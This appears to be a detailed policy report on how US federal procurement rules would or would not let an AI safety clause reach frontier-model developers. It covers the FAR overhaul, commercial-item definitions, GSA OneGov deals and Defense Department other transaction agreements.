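# Would AI safety clauses in the Federal Acquisition Regulation reach frontier models? Commercial-product exemptions and other transaction agreements

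## What are federal contract rules, and what would an AI safety clause add?

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is the common rulebook for contracts made by US executive agencies. Contracting officers, who have authority to sign for the government, follow it when they run a competition, write a contract and manage the work afterwards. The FAR dates from 1983, took effect in 1984 and has run to over 2,000 pages, according to Wright's *Overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation and its Impact to Army Acquisition* (2026).

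Contract terms can work as a kind of regulation, since a company that wants the sale has to accept them. Congress has long used them for purposes beyond price and quality. Defense suppliers, for example, make declarations about the Arab boycott of Israel and about goods from Xinjiang. An AI safety clause would use contract terms in the same way to regulate the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. It would work only if it were included in the contracts agencies actually use to buy those models, which depends on technical rules about how clauses get into contracts.

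### Who writes the rules, and how a clause reaches a contract

Four bodies issue the FAR together (FAR Council, June 2026): the Office of Federal Procurement Policy (OFPP), part of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB); the Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War; the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs buying programs for other agencies; and NASA. The OFPP administrator chairs the FAR Council, according to the council's statement of its rulemaking priorities. Under 41 U.S.C. 1707, the council must publish significant changes and take public comment before making them final.

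Agencies add their own supplements to the FAR, such as the Defense Department's DFARS and GSA's GSAR, and each applies only to contracts under that agency's rules. An agency can also issue a class deviation, an instruction to its contracting officers to use text that differs from the codified regulation for a whole class of contracts. Deviations used to be for exceptions, but since 2025 they have covered nearly the whole FAR. Many passages therefore now exist in three versions: the codified text in the Code of Federal Regulations, the deviation text that agencies use day to day, and the text the FAR Council has proposed as the permanent replacement.

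Most of the FAR is addressed to officials, and a company generally takes on a FAR duty only when its contract contains the matching clause. Part 52 contains the text of the standard clauses, and the other parts prescribe when to use each one. A contracting officer includes the prescribed clauses in the solicitation, often listing only their numbers and titles. (Strictly, a "clause" binds the contractor after award, while terms that bind bidders before award are "provisions.") The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 12* refers contracting officers to a 2023 deviation that lets the department's contract-writing system select the applicable clauses automatically.

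A new clause applies to an existing contract only if the parties modify the contract to include it. It binds the company that signed, so if an agency buys a model from a reseller, the developer owes nothing under the clause unless it includes a flowdown, a duty to put the clause into subcontracts. If a contracting officer forgets to include the clause, the government may be unable to enforce it. Courts have read missing mandatory clauses into contracts since the *Christian* decision of 1963, but only when the clause expresses a deeply rooted procurement policy, which a new AI clause might well not do.

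### Why commercial products have rules of their own

Before 1994, a company that sold mainly to the public could face many extra requirements when it sold to the government. It might have to certify its cost data, follow federal cost accounting standards, open its records to auditors, and build to a government specification even when an ordinary product would have worked. Firms that set prices by the market often had no cost records in the form the government wanted. Some firms kept their government work in a separate division, and others did not bid.

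Congress asked for a review of procurement law in its defense authorization act for 1991. The resulting advisory panel, the Section 800 Panel, examined some 600 statutes and in January 1993 recommended repealing or amending almost half of them. The Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act, which President Clinton signed on October 13, 1994, adopted much of the panel's thinking. The act requires agencies to prefer commercial products that meet their needs. Agencies buy these products under lighter rules, now in FAR Part 12, which exempt the purchases from certain procurement laws and limit the terms an agency may add.

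The act was a bargain in which the government would give up many of its special conditions in return for access to the ordinary market. A safety duty that private customers do not ask for appears to be the kind of special condition the act was meant to keep out. This is not an argument against such a duty, but it puts whoever drafts the clause at a disadvantage.

### The sample clause

Suppose that a contract for a frontier model contained the following:

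> The developer shall (a) publish a safety framework and follow it; (b) give government testers access to each new frontier model before release; and (c) report any serious safety incident to the government within 72 hours.

A safety framework here is a document in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The wording is illustrative. A real clause would need to define "frontier model", "release" and "serious safety incident", and those definitions could take up pages.

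The clause would add a promise that the government could enforce as a customer. If the developer broke it, the agency could demand a correction or, in a serious enough case, terminate the contract. A developer that knowingly made false claims of compliance to get paid could be liable under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover triple damages. The clause would not bind companies that sell nothing to the government.

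Of the three duties, incident reporting, in part (c), is the most familiar in federal procurement. The law firm Wiley, in *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026), reports that the council's June proposals would standardize reporting times at 72 hours across the FAR's supply-chain and information-security requirements, so part (c) would match a deadline contractors would already face elsewhere. Contract clauses mostly concern the work under the contract. Parts (a) and (b) are more unusual because they govern how the developer behaves toward everyone, and (b) falls due before the government has bought the model, perhaps before it has decided to. One precedent for a broader clause is the ban on certain Chinese telecommunications equipment in Section 889 of the 2019 defense authorization act, which covers equipment that contractors use as well as equipment they supply.

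Members of both parties in Congress have proposed tying federal AI contracts to safety practices. In November 2023, Senators Jerry Moran and Mark Warner introduced the Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act, which would have had the FAR Council write clauses based on the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI risk framework. In June 2024, Senators Gary Peters and Thom Tillis introduced the PREPARED for AI Act, which would have required AI contracts to include terms on adverse-incident reporting and other matters. Neither passed before that Congress ended. Both bills dealt mainly with the risks of AI systems in government use, while the sample clause also asks for access before a model's general release. GSA has since drafted an AI clause for commercial contracts. Some of the pressure on the FAR Council concerns the lack of an acquisition rule on how agencies may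 use AI to evaluate bids. Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026) describes these calls for standards.

### Four places the clause could come from

The same words can have very different reach depending on who put them there.

The sample clause would have the strongest legal basis if Congress enacted it and stated in the statute that it applies to purchases of commercial products and services. The FAR Council would then have to write the clause into the commercial rules, and only Congress could remove the duty.

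Congress could also enact the same duties without mentioning commercial products. Under the 1994 act, the new law would then generally not apply to commercial contracts unless the FAR Council found in writing that exempting them would not be in the government's best interest. A bill that requires testing and incident reporting could therefore miss most of the market if it doesn't say that it covers commercial products.

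An executive order is faster. President Trump's Order 14402, on efficiency and accountability in contracting, was published on April 30, 2026. *FAR Overhaul Updates for Parts 16 and 52* (2026) records that the FAR Council had written it into the deviation text of those parts by July 1. But a president can only direct contracting within the authority Congress has given, and the next president can revoke the order. After President Biden's 2021 order on COVID-19 precautions for contractors, agencies began adding the required clause by deviation within weeks, but federal courts blocked enforcement in much of the country, and Biden revoked the order in May 2023.

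The remaining source is agency policy, under which the FAR Council, a single department or even one contracting officer adds the clause without a specific command from Congress or the president. This source is the easiest to use but also the weakest, and current policy discourages it. Executive Order 14275, which directed the current rewrite of the FAR, says the regulation should contain only provisions "required by statute or essential to sound procurement." The Department of War's deviation reflects this. It includes a table of the DFARS provisions that must go into solicitations for commercial products, with the source of each. Thirteen of the fifteen provisions rest on statutes, one rests on federal standards for controlled unclassified information, and the department lists the source of the last only as "Other".

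Clauses not required by statute also face periodic review. Wiley's running guide to the rewrite, *FAR Overhaul Class Deviations*, says that under the deviation text of Part 1, non-statutory provisions expire after four years unless the FAR Council renews them. Under the June 2026 proposal, according to Wiley, the council would instead periodically ask the public whether to let such provisions lapse, and each would stay in force until a rulemaking removed it. OMB puts the review interval at no more than four years, while Wiley's account of the proposal says five. The proposed review would cover only provisions that neither a statute nor an executive order requires, so it would apply to a safety clause based on agency policy but not to the same clause based on an executive order. The council could also announce in the Federal Register that it will no longer enforce a clause, even in contracts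 that already contain it.

The new Part 1 could help an official who wants to try a safety term on a single contract. Its deviation text, as quoted in the Wiley guide, lets acquisition staff assume that they may use a practice that serves the government's interest if the FAR does not address it and no law, order or other regulation forbids it. But Part 12 does address added terms in commercial contracts, so this permission may not cover a safety term in one. Part 1 also gives contracting officers more discretion over how and when to apply rules to a specific contract, which they could use to resist a safety clause as easily as to add one.

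### The overhaul of 2025 and 2026

The government is rewriting the entire FAR. President Trump signed Executive Order 14275, "Restoring Common Sense to Federal Procurement", on April 15, 2025, giving OFPP and the FAR Council 180 days to amend the regulation. OMB named the project the Revolutionary FAR Overhaul in a May 2 memorandum, M-25-26.

The council started with deviations and left formal rulemaking for later. It wrote model text part by part and posted it on a government website without publishing it in the Federal Register, as the National Law Review notes. Agencies then had 30 days to adopt each part through their own class deviations, which gave the text its force. Virtually every agency did so, and according to Wiley's *FAR and DFARS Overhaul*, many have already issued solicitations and contracts on the new terms. A supplier bidding today may therefore be working under text that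 is not in the Code of Federal Regulations.

The model text for Part 12 appeared on August 14, 2025. Mondaq's *FAR Council Issues Rewrites to FAR Parts 8 and 12* reports that the text cut the provisions and clauses for commercial purchases from 154 to 108. It also removed clause 52.212-5, a long checklist where contracting officers marked which statutes and executive orders applied to a commercial contract, and replaced it with tables of required clauses at section 12.205. OFPP told agencies they could immediately start dropping a third of the requirements from future contracts, saying that no statute or executive order called for them and that they had little to do with results. In practice, the sample clause would now need a row in one of those tables, because without one a contracting officer buying a commercial product would have no standing instruction to include it.

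The change took effect at the Defense Department on February 1, 2026. Contracting officers there must now use the overhauled Part 12 instead of the codified text, along with a rewritten DFARS Part 212, until the department rescinds the deviation or the regulations incorporate it. JD Supra's *DoD Seeks Contractors' Input on Major Defense FAR Supplement Overhaul* reports that on February 13 Michael Duffey, the under secretary for acquisition, wrote to defense contractors asking them to recommend further cuts or changes to both the FAR and the DFARS.

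Formal rulemaking began on June 23, 2026, with four proposed rules that cover 20 parts by Wiley's count and 17 by OMB's. They include Part 39, on information technology, and Part 40, on information security and supply-chain restrictions, the two parts where an AI safety clause would fit most naturally. Each rule has a table showing which of its clauses belong in commercial contracts and which flow down to commercial subcontracts. The council is considering moving every clause to a new Subpart 52.4, so the clause numbers in current contracts may change. Comments on this first package closed on July 23.

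The second package, on September 18, covered Part 12 itself. Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026) predicts that the changes to Part 12 and to Part 15, on negotiated contracts, will affect contractors more than anything else in the package. The Part 12 proposal would streamline and reduce the requirements for buying commercial products and services, continuing the direction of the 2025 deviation. Part 12 would also take in the commercial rules on publicizing contracts, which the June proposals would move out of Part 5. On September 22, GSA published a companion proposal to move the ordering procedures for its Federal Supply Schedules, the standing price lists from which agencies order, out of the FAR and into the GSAR. If that proposal goes through, GSA will write some of the rules for buying commercial software.

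Comments on the September rules were due by October 19. Six days before the deadline, Ross Nodurft's FedScoop commentary *The government is asking industry to help rewrite how it buys technology* (2026) called the rewrite a big opportunity for industry and urged companies to respond. By then, Kevin Rhodes, the OFPP administrator who had led the overhaul, was staying on only in a limited role to help finish it, according to Federal News Network's *In 'unusual arrangement,' Rhodes continues to drive FAR overhaul* (2026).

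In June, Wiley reported that final rules were widely expected to take effect in 2026. By late September, the council had begun eight of its twelve planned rulemakings but had given no date for finishing any of them, and no final rule had appeared by the end of October. Until the council issues a final rule for Part 12, the old text remains the codified law, but contracting officers buy frontier models under the deviation text.

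## How does the US government buy frontier models?

Federal agencies get frontier models through GSA price lists, through cloud services and contractors' software that have the models built in, and through the Defense Department's direct agreements with developers. Most public information concerns four developers: OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and xAI (Grok). An agency may be able to get the same model through more than one of these routes, which have different rules.

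### Schedule orders and the OneGov deals

Under the Federal Supply Schedules, also called the Multiple Award Schedule, GSA negotiates a contract with each seller, and agencies place orders against it. GSA (2025) announced on August 5, 2025 that it was adding Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to the Schedule. Schedule orders are FAR purchases of commercial products or services, so Part 12 applies to them along with the Schedule's own ordering procedures.

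A GSA spokesperson said in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT* that the Schedule price of ChatGPT Enterprise had been $191 per user a year. On August 6, GSA (2025) announced that an entire agency could have it for $1. This was the first AI deal under OneGov, GSA's program for negotiating government-wide prices with technology companies. Within two months, GSA had made similar deals with the other three developers. It opened the Anthropic offer to all three branches of government (GSA, 2025), and GSA (2025) described xAI's price of $0.42 per agency as the lowest yet.

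OpenAI and Anthropic have since moved to charging by the token, the unit of text by which developers meter use. The OpenAI deal has no platform fee and no minimum spend, according to Will (2026), in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*, and OpenAI gives its term as 27 months from October 1, 2026. Anthropic's replacement deal also has no minimum purchase, as Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, reported in October. Google has kept its promotional price and extended it twice, most recently in November, as Will (2026), in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*, found from an update to a GSA website. The current terms below come from GSA's *Buy SI*, a page for agency buyers last updated on November 25, 2026. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, which is the page's term for AI.)

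| Product | First OneGov price | Price in late November 2026 | Current offer ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 per agency (August 2025) | 50% off tokens | December 2028 |
| Claude | $1 (August 2025) | 40% off tokens | January 2029 |
| Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency (August 2025) | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 |
| Grok for Government | $0.42 per agency (September 2025) | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 |

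The company that signs the contract is often not the developer. On its page, GSA tells agencies to contact a reseller for all four products. One of these resellers, Carahsoft, advertised the first OpenAI offer in *OpenAI ChatGPT Enterprise for Government Procurement through GSA OneGov*. Under the new OpenAI deal, agencies can also buy directly from OpenAI or through cloud marketplaces. A reseller has no safety framework to publish and no unreleased model to hand over for testing, so the sample clause would achieve little in a reseller's contract unless it flowed down to the developer or the developer made a separate promise.

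Central negotiation might make such a promise easier to get. Laura Stanton, then acting head of GSA's buying arm, argued in August 2026 that agencies buying separately get different terms and end up "losing leverage". By this reasoning, GSA could ask for a safety term once and have it cover every OneGov order. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, thinks the government has already lost its leverage because of the steep discounts. She wrote in March that agencies should secure terms during the promotional period, because once staff depend on a tool, the agency cannot easily stop using it. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) quotes both. OpenAI's and Anthropic's promotional periods are now over. The benefits that GSA and OpenAI publicized in September were discounts, training, data protections and access to a cybersecurity product, none of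 which resembles the sample clause.

GSA also runs USAi, a platform where agencies can evaluate models. Agencies pay GSA a platform fee plus the cost of their usage, so they apparently have no contracts of their own with the developers.

### Cloud providers and integrators

An agency with a cloud contract may not need to buy a model separately. GSA reminds buyers on its page that they might already have AI through existing software or a government cloud platform. A Reuters report carried by LexisNexis describes a partnership under which OpenAI sells to the government through Amazon Web Services (AWS). OpenAI had first changed its agreement with Microsoft so that it could sell to national security customers through rival clouds.

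The government usually buys frontier models through orders under a cloud company's standing contract, and the records of these orders can show little about what was bought. HigherGov, which republishes federal procurement records, lists one such order (*HC105023D0002-HC105025F0041*) that a Navy command placed with Google's public-sector company in August 2025, for up to $6,825,000 over three years and four months. The only description is "enterprise cloud offerings", so Gemini could account for much of that money or none of it.

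Some frontier models reach the government through integrators, which are contractors that combine other companies' technology into a working system. In a July 2025 statement quoted in Mobility Engineering's *Google, OpenAI to Lead Development of AI Agents for Department of Defense*, Anthropic said that Claude was already in use on classified networks through Palantir, a data-analysis company. Palantir runs the Maven Smart System, which the military uses for targeting and other purposes. The Defense Department told MeriTalk the same month that it was also providing models through an Army workspace powered by a product called Ask Sage, and by embedding them in Maven and in its data platform, Advana.

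When the government buys a model through an integrator, the law that applies to the government's side depends on its agreement with the integrator, which may be a FAR contract or something else. The developer supplies the integrator under a private deal. The government can also keep a system and change the model inside it. After the department fell out with Anthropic over limits on military use, it kept Maven and replaced the model. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that Maven users had ChatGPT and Grok by September 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A safety clause in an integrator's contract would therefore need a flowdown that applied to each new developer.

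### The four prototype agreements of 2025

The Defense Department has also dealt with the developers directly, through other transaction agreements (OTs). An OT is a binding agreement made under special statutory authority. It is not a procurement contract, a grant or a cooperative agreement, and the FAR does not apply to it.

The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) made the first of these awards to OpenAI in June 2025. The award is a fixed-amount prototype OT (HQ0883-25-9-0012) for "prototype frontier AI capabilities" in warfighting and office work. The department announced a value of $200 million and expected the work to end in July 2026. At award it obligated $1,999,998 from its research budget, according to the announcement reproduced in HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*.

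A ceiling is the most the government could spend under an agreement, while an obligation is money it has legally committed. When the department awarded OpenAI's agreement, it obligated 1% of the ceiling. It could spend the rest only by taking further steps, such as exercising options, which it was not required to do.

On July 14, CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI, and described all four companies' awards as having a $200 million ceiling each. Breaking Defense (2025) called this splitting $600 million evenly among the three new companies, while noting that the full amount depended on the office exercising its options. The procurement records look much smaller:

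- HigherGov's *HQ08832590013* describes Google's agreement as worth up to $1,999,998.
- HigherGov's *HQ08832590014* lists $1,999,998 obligated to Anthropic.
- HigherGov's *HQ08832590015* lists the same amount for AIQ Phase LLC of San Francisco, which is presumably the entity through which xAI signed, since the department named xAI as the fourth company.

The four agreements started with a total of about $8 million, against a combined ceiling of $800 million. The records for Anthropic and AIQ Phase date from August 2025, so they would not show money added later.

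### What followed the prototypes

The department extended OpenAI's agreement from June 15, 2026 to June 15, 2027 and raised its potential value by one dollar, to $1,999,999, according to its record, last modified on March 31, 2026. In August 2025, the Anthropic and AIQ Phase records already listed end dates of July 14, 2027, although the department's announcements gave July 2026 for all three awards.

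For *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) obtained over 400 pages of paperwork through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, including all four agreements and later amendments. Besides changing dates, the department expanded OpenAI's prototype deal through an amendment, P00003. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that OpenAI and the government signed a document on February 6, 2026 agreeing to a version of this amendment, though OpenAI and the Pentagon maintain that the text released to Biddle was only a draft.

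A prototype OT can also lead to a production agreement, under which the government buys the finished product at scale. An OpenAI spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the project was "structured to lead into a potential follow-on production agreement" (*Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for 'frontier AI' projects*). No production agreement with any of the four companies appears to be public.

The department's most widely available AI service is GenAI.mil, a portal intended for more than 3 million service members, civilian staff and contractors. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini for Government. OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and xAI's Grok joined on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Before its dispute with Anthropic, the department had also planned to include Claude. The models on the portal are cleared for sensitive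 but unclassified data.

The legal instrument behind GenAI.mil does not appear to be public, which leaves a large gap in any account of how the government buys frontier models. The first product on the portal has the same name as Google's OneGov offer, so the department may have bought it as a commercial service, in which case FAR Part 12 would apply. It could equally have used Google's OT or a successor to it, which would put the purchase outside the FAR entirely.

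How the department buys models for classified networks is only slightly clearer. On May 1, 2026, it signed agreements with seven companies to put their AI on these networks (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). PYMNTS, citing Reuters, lists them as SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection AI, Microsoft and AWS, and says the agreements cover secret and top-secret networks. Not all of the seven are primarily model developers. AWS and Microsoft also run clouds that host other companies' models, so the department could get the same model through both its developer's agreement and a cloud company's.

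OpenAI had announced its own classified agreement earlier in the year, and OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* sets out some of the terms. One of Biddle's documents covers OpenAI's deployment on classified networks. Biddle describes the documents as paperwork from the 2025 deals and their amendments, so the department probably amended the existing OT rather than signing a new procurement contract. The government had not yet produced the equivalent documents for the other 2025 awardees when Biddle wrote in September. The instruments behind the May agreements do not appear to be public.

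### What the spending data can show

Public data are not enough to determine what share of federal spending on frontier models goes through each route. That share matters because a safety clause limited to FAR contracts would miss whatever agencies buy through OTs.

In OneGov's first year, prices were too low for spending to reflect use. A GSA official said in May 2026 that agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI offerings, which made the tools available to about 3.4 million people. At a dollar or less per agency, those orders would come to little more than $120, unless some included paid extras. Agencies generally do not have to report purchases that small to the federal contract database. GSA's headline figure of $1.4 billion saved on AI tools for about 3.5 million employees, or $400 per person, is an estimate of money the government did not spend. Token pricing should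 leave a clearer record from late 2026, although the vendor recorded for an order may be a reseller that also sells many other companies' products.

As in the Navy example, cloud orders give one total for everything. In integrators' contracts, the models are one level further down, among the subcontracts, and public subcontract data is not reliable enough to identify them. Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, reports that a security researcher had inserted two artificial $1 subawards to OpenAI into official databases, where they were still visible.

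OTs are harder to find than contracts. Poulson notes that USAspending.gov, the government's main public spending site, omits them. They appear in the federal procurement database, but since February 2026 the government has redirected that database's visitors to a site that requires a login. Poulson found a second OpenAI agreement there, for "AI platform training" at US Cyber Command, that had attracted almost no attention. The command obligated $3.5 million for a single year starting in October 2025, according to HigherGov's *HB00012690001*. That is 75% more than the obligation on the well-known "$200 million" agreement, so ranking OpenAI's defense deals by ceiling would not show which had the most money obligated.

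A production contract that grew out of a prototype may not be traceable to it either. GAO, Congress's audit office, reviewed 18 weapon systems that used prototype OTs and recommended that the Defense Department develop a systematic way to track the standard production contracts that result, and the department agreed. GAO's sample covered weapons rather than AI and did not represent all OTs, but a frontier model that moved from a prototype OT to an ordinary contract would raise the same tracking problem.

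The visible sums, about $8 million at award for the four prototypes and $3.5 million for the Cyber Command agreement, are therefore a minimum. There is no figure for GenAI.mil or the May 2026 agreements. Counts of people with access don't establish the shares either. The 3.5 million people GSA reports for OneGov and the 3 million intended for GenAI.mil may overlap, and both figures count everyone who could use a model, whether or not they do.

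| Route | Legal instrument | Spending visible to the public | Governing rules | Who would have to accept the sample clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSA Schedule, including OneGov | Order against a Schedule contract | Little so far; first-year prices of $1 or less per agency | FAR Part 12, Schedule ordering procedures and GSAR | Usually a reseller |
| Cloud provider | Usually an order under a standing cloud contract | Order totals, with no separate figure for AI | FAR, usually Part 12, and the agency's supplement | The cloud company |
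| Integrator | The integrator's agreement with the government, plus a private deal with the developer | The integrator's total | Those of the integrator's agreement | The integrator |
| 2025 prototype awards | OT | About $2 million each at award, under $200 million ceilings | The OT statute and the agreement's own terms; not the FAR | The developer |
| GenAI.mil | Not public | None | FAR Part 12 if a commercial purchase; not the FAR if an OT | Depends on the instrument |
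| Classified networks, 2026 | Probably an amended OT for OpenAI; not public for the others | None | Not the FAR where the instrument is an OT | The developer or the cloud company |

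## Are government versions of frontier models still commercial products?

FAR Part 12 normally covers only purchases of commercial products or services. An ordinary ChatGPT subscription qualifies, but private customers cannot buy some of the models that agencies use on classified networks. Anthropic announced one such family, Claude Gov, in June 2025. It said the models were for national security customers, refused less often when working with classified information, and better understood intelligence and defense documents.

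If a model like this is not commercial, the agency would normally buy it under the FAR's rules for negotiated contracts. More procurement laws apply under those rules, and officials have more freedom to add terms, so the sample clause would be easier to include. But the legal definitions of "commercial" are broad enough to cover most government versions, and the Defense Department often doesn't have to apply them.

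### What makes a product commercial

The definitions are in title 41 of the U.S. Code, and FAR 2.101 restates them with some additions. The FAR wording here is the codified text, and the Department of War's Part 12 deviation still refers contracting officers to FAR 2.101 for the definitions.

A product is a "commercial product" under 41 U.S.C. 103 if it meets any one of several tests. Under the main test, the product must be "of a type" that the public or non-government organizations customarily use for non-governmental purposes, and the seller must have sold, leased or licensed it to the general public, or offered to do so.

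The words "of a type" mean that private customers need only use the same kind of product, not the identical one. The statute doesn't specify how broadly to define that kind. Claude Gov is a general-purpose language model, a kind that businesses use every day, but it also belongs to the much narrower category of models trained for classified work, which businesses don't use. The second part of the test is stricter because, read literally, it requires the seller to have offered the product itself to the public, which Anthropic has not done with Claude Gov.

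Officials have sometimes interpreted the main test very broadly. In the 1990s the Air Force bought the C-130J, a military transport aircraft, as a commercial item. The Defense Department's inspector general concluded in 2004 that this was unjustified, and the Air Force later moved the program to an ordinary negotiated contract. In 2012 the department asked Congress to delete "of a type" from the definition, but the phrase remains.

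A product also qualifies as commercial if it evolved from a commercial product through advances in technology or performance and will reach the commercial market in time for the government's delivery date. A new model that the developer is about to release to the public meets this test, but a version reserved for the government does not, nor does a model that an agency wants months before its public release.

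Modified products can qualify as commercial in two ways under section 103, which appears on the U.S. Code's *Commercial service* page. The statute allows changes "of a type customarily available in the commercial marketplace" without limiting their size. Changes that only the government wants must be minor. The statute does not define "minor", but under FAR 2.101 a minor modification does not significantly alter the product's non-governmental function or essential physical characteristics, or change the purpose of a process. Contracting officers compare the modification's value and size with those of the final product. They may use dollar figures and percentages as guides, but neither is conclusive.

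The statute also covers combinations of commercial products that sellers customarily combine for the public. A last test could apply to a model sold only to governments. The company must have developed the product entirely at private expense and sold it competitively, in substantial quantities, to multiple state and local governments or multiple foreign governments. A developer that sold its government version widely to US allies might eventually meet this test. A version built with funds from a prototype agreement would probably fail, because federal money would have paid for some of its development.

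### Is access to a hosted model a product or a service?

Most customers use a frontier model by sending requests to servers run by the developer or a cloud company, without ever receiving a copy of the model. That looks more like a service than a product, and the legal tests for the two are different.

Under 41 U.S.C. 103a, a service can be commercial in two main ways. It can be installation, maintenance, training or another service that supports a commercial product, if the supplier offers similar services to the public at the same time and on similar terms. It can also be a type of service that suppliers sell competitively and in substantial quantities in the commercial market. Those sales must be at catalog or market prices, for specific tasks or outcomes, and under standard commercial terms.

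Hosted models mostly fit the second description, since developers compete for customers, publish their prices and have standard terms. They fit the requirement of "specific tasks performed or specific outcomes to be achieved" less well, because a customer who pays by the token is buying capacity to use for almost anything. A contracting officer could treat each response as a task, though Congress probably did not have anything like this in mind when it wrote the definition.

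Congress has since given the Defense Department a clearer answer. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, signed on December 18, 2025, lets the department buy "consumption-based solutions", meaning services it pays for by metered use at fixed unit prices. Briefing Papers' *A Comprehensive Review Of The Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* explains that these can combine software, hardware, data and labor. Another section covers payment for commercial services that the department gets through metered use or a technology subscription. Token pricing and per-user subscriptions closely match these descriptions. Neither section amends the general definitions in title 41, so the classification is less certain for civilian agencies.

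Calling access a service makes a government-only version easier to treat as commercial, because the services test depends on whether suppliers sell that type of service and doesn't require that the public be able to buy this particular one. But it also seems to rule out treating the version as a commercially available off-the-shelf (COTS) item, because 41 U.S.C. 104 limits that status to commercial products. The product must also meet the main test, be sold in substantial quantities, and be offered to the government "without modification, in the same form" as in the market. COTS items are exempt from more procurement laws than other commercial products are.

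The sample clause would not by itself make a service noncommercial, because the requirement of standard terms concerns how suppliers sell that type of service in the market rather than the terms of any one government contract. Part 12 may still restrict the clause.

### Four ways to deploy the same model

The table applies these tests to four deployments. No published ruling appears to decide any of these cases for a frontier model, so the entries are interpretations of the definitions.

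| What the agency gets | Best basis for commercial status | Main doubt | COTS item? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot subscription | Commercial service | Whether metered access is a "specific task" | Only if access counts as a product |
| Same model on an accredited government cloud | Commercial service of a type sold to private customers | How far the hosting differs from commercial hosting | Probably not |
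| Copy on an air-gapped network | Commercial product, perhaps with customary or minor modifications | How much custom engineering the deployment needs | Only if private customers can buy the same package |
| Model retrained for government use | Minor modification if a product; "of a type" if a service | Whether retraining significantly alters its function | No |

Moving a model to an accredited cloud changes how it is hosted more than it changes the model itself. The operator may have to store data in the United States, restrict which staff can reach the servers, and keep more detailed logs. Banks, hospitals and defense manufacturers ask for similar controls, and Amazon Web Services offers its GovCloud regions to regulated private companies as well as agencies. A contracting officer could therefore reasonably treat these changes as modifications customary in the commercial market, or the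 whole arrangement as the same type of service that commercial customers buy.

An air-gapped network has no connection to the internet, so the supplier has to install the model inside it. In 2024 Microsoft set up GPT-4 in an air-gapped cloud for US intelligence agencies. If an agency gets a licensed copy to run on its own equipment, the purchase looks like a software license, and therefore a product. The same model could then be a service on one network and a product on another. Google sells an air-gapped version of its cloud, with Gemini available on it, to regulated businesses as well as governments, which helps to show that this kind of modification is customary.

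Installing and maintaining the system may need separate treatment. This work counts as a supporting commercial service only if the supplier does similar work for the public on similar terms, which may be hard to show for engineers with security clearances working in a secret facility. Isolation would also weaken part (c) of the sample clause, because a developer that can't see how people are using its model may not learn of a serious incident in time to report it within 72 hours, or at all, unless the agency tells it.

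Retraining is the hardest case. A developer selling Claude Gov as a product could argue that it still drafts, summarizes, translates and writes code as the public version does. Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) also generally costs a small fraction of the original training. There is therefore a good argument that light retraining is a minor modification under the FAR's criteria of function, size and value.

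The opposing argument is that refusals are part of the model's function, so a government version that helps with tasks the public version refuses has a capability that other customers don't have. But the FAR test concerns changes to the *non-governmental* function, and a model that does everything it did before, plus some government work, has arguably kept that function intact. The opposing argument would be stronger if the retraining made the model worse at ordinary uses, or if the government paid for a long training run on intelligence data.

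Lower refusal rates may also become a customary modification. Cloud companies have long sold fine-tuning to private customers, and OpenAI gives vetted cybersecurity professionals more permissive access to its models through a special program. The more often developers make such changes for private customers, the easier it will be to argue that a more permissive government version is also a customary modification, which would not have to be minor.

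None of these tests measures risk. A cheap round of fine-tuning could remove most of a model's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, and a contracting officer could still find that the modification was minor. The sample clause should therefore not rely on commercial status to separate ordinary models from unusually dangerous ones. It would also need its own definition of "new frontier model", since Anthropic could otherwise argue that a retrained version is the same model it has already tested. If "release" meant release to the public, part (b) would not require testing of a version that only the government gets.

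### When the Defense Department can skip the definition

For most commercial purchases above the simplified acquisition threshold, generally $350,000, a defense contracting officer must determine in writing that the item meets the definition of a commercial product or service. Under the deviation text of DFARS 212.001-70, an official one level higher must approve the determination if it relies on certain tests, including those for modified products, combinations, products offered but not yet sold, and services sold competitively in the market. A government version of a frontier model would probably need this second approval whether the department called it a product or a service.

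Contracting officers can often avoid deciding whether a government version is commercial. Under 10 U.S.C. 3457, the Defense Department may treat anything from a nontraditional defense contractor as commercial. Such a contractor is, roughly, a firm that has not recently held a defense contract subject to the full federal cost accounting standards. The department must treat the firm's services as commercial to the extent that the business unit uses the same pool of employees as for its commercial customers and prices the work similarly. A hosted government model might meet those conditions if the developer's regular engineers ran it and the developer charged by the token. If a separate team of cleared staff ran it, the mandatory treatment would be harder to claim, but the department could still choose to treat the service as commercial.

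DFARS's *Supplies and Services Provided by Nontraditional Defense Contractors* (2023), a provision for defense solicitations, states that using commercial procedures in this way "does not mean the supplies or services are commercial." So the department could buy a heavily retrained model under Part 12 without anyone deciding whether the modifications were minor.

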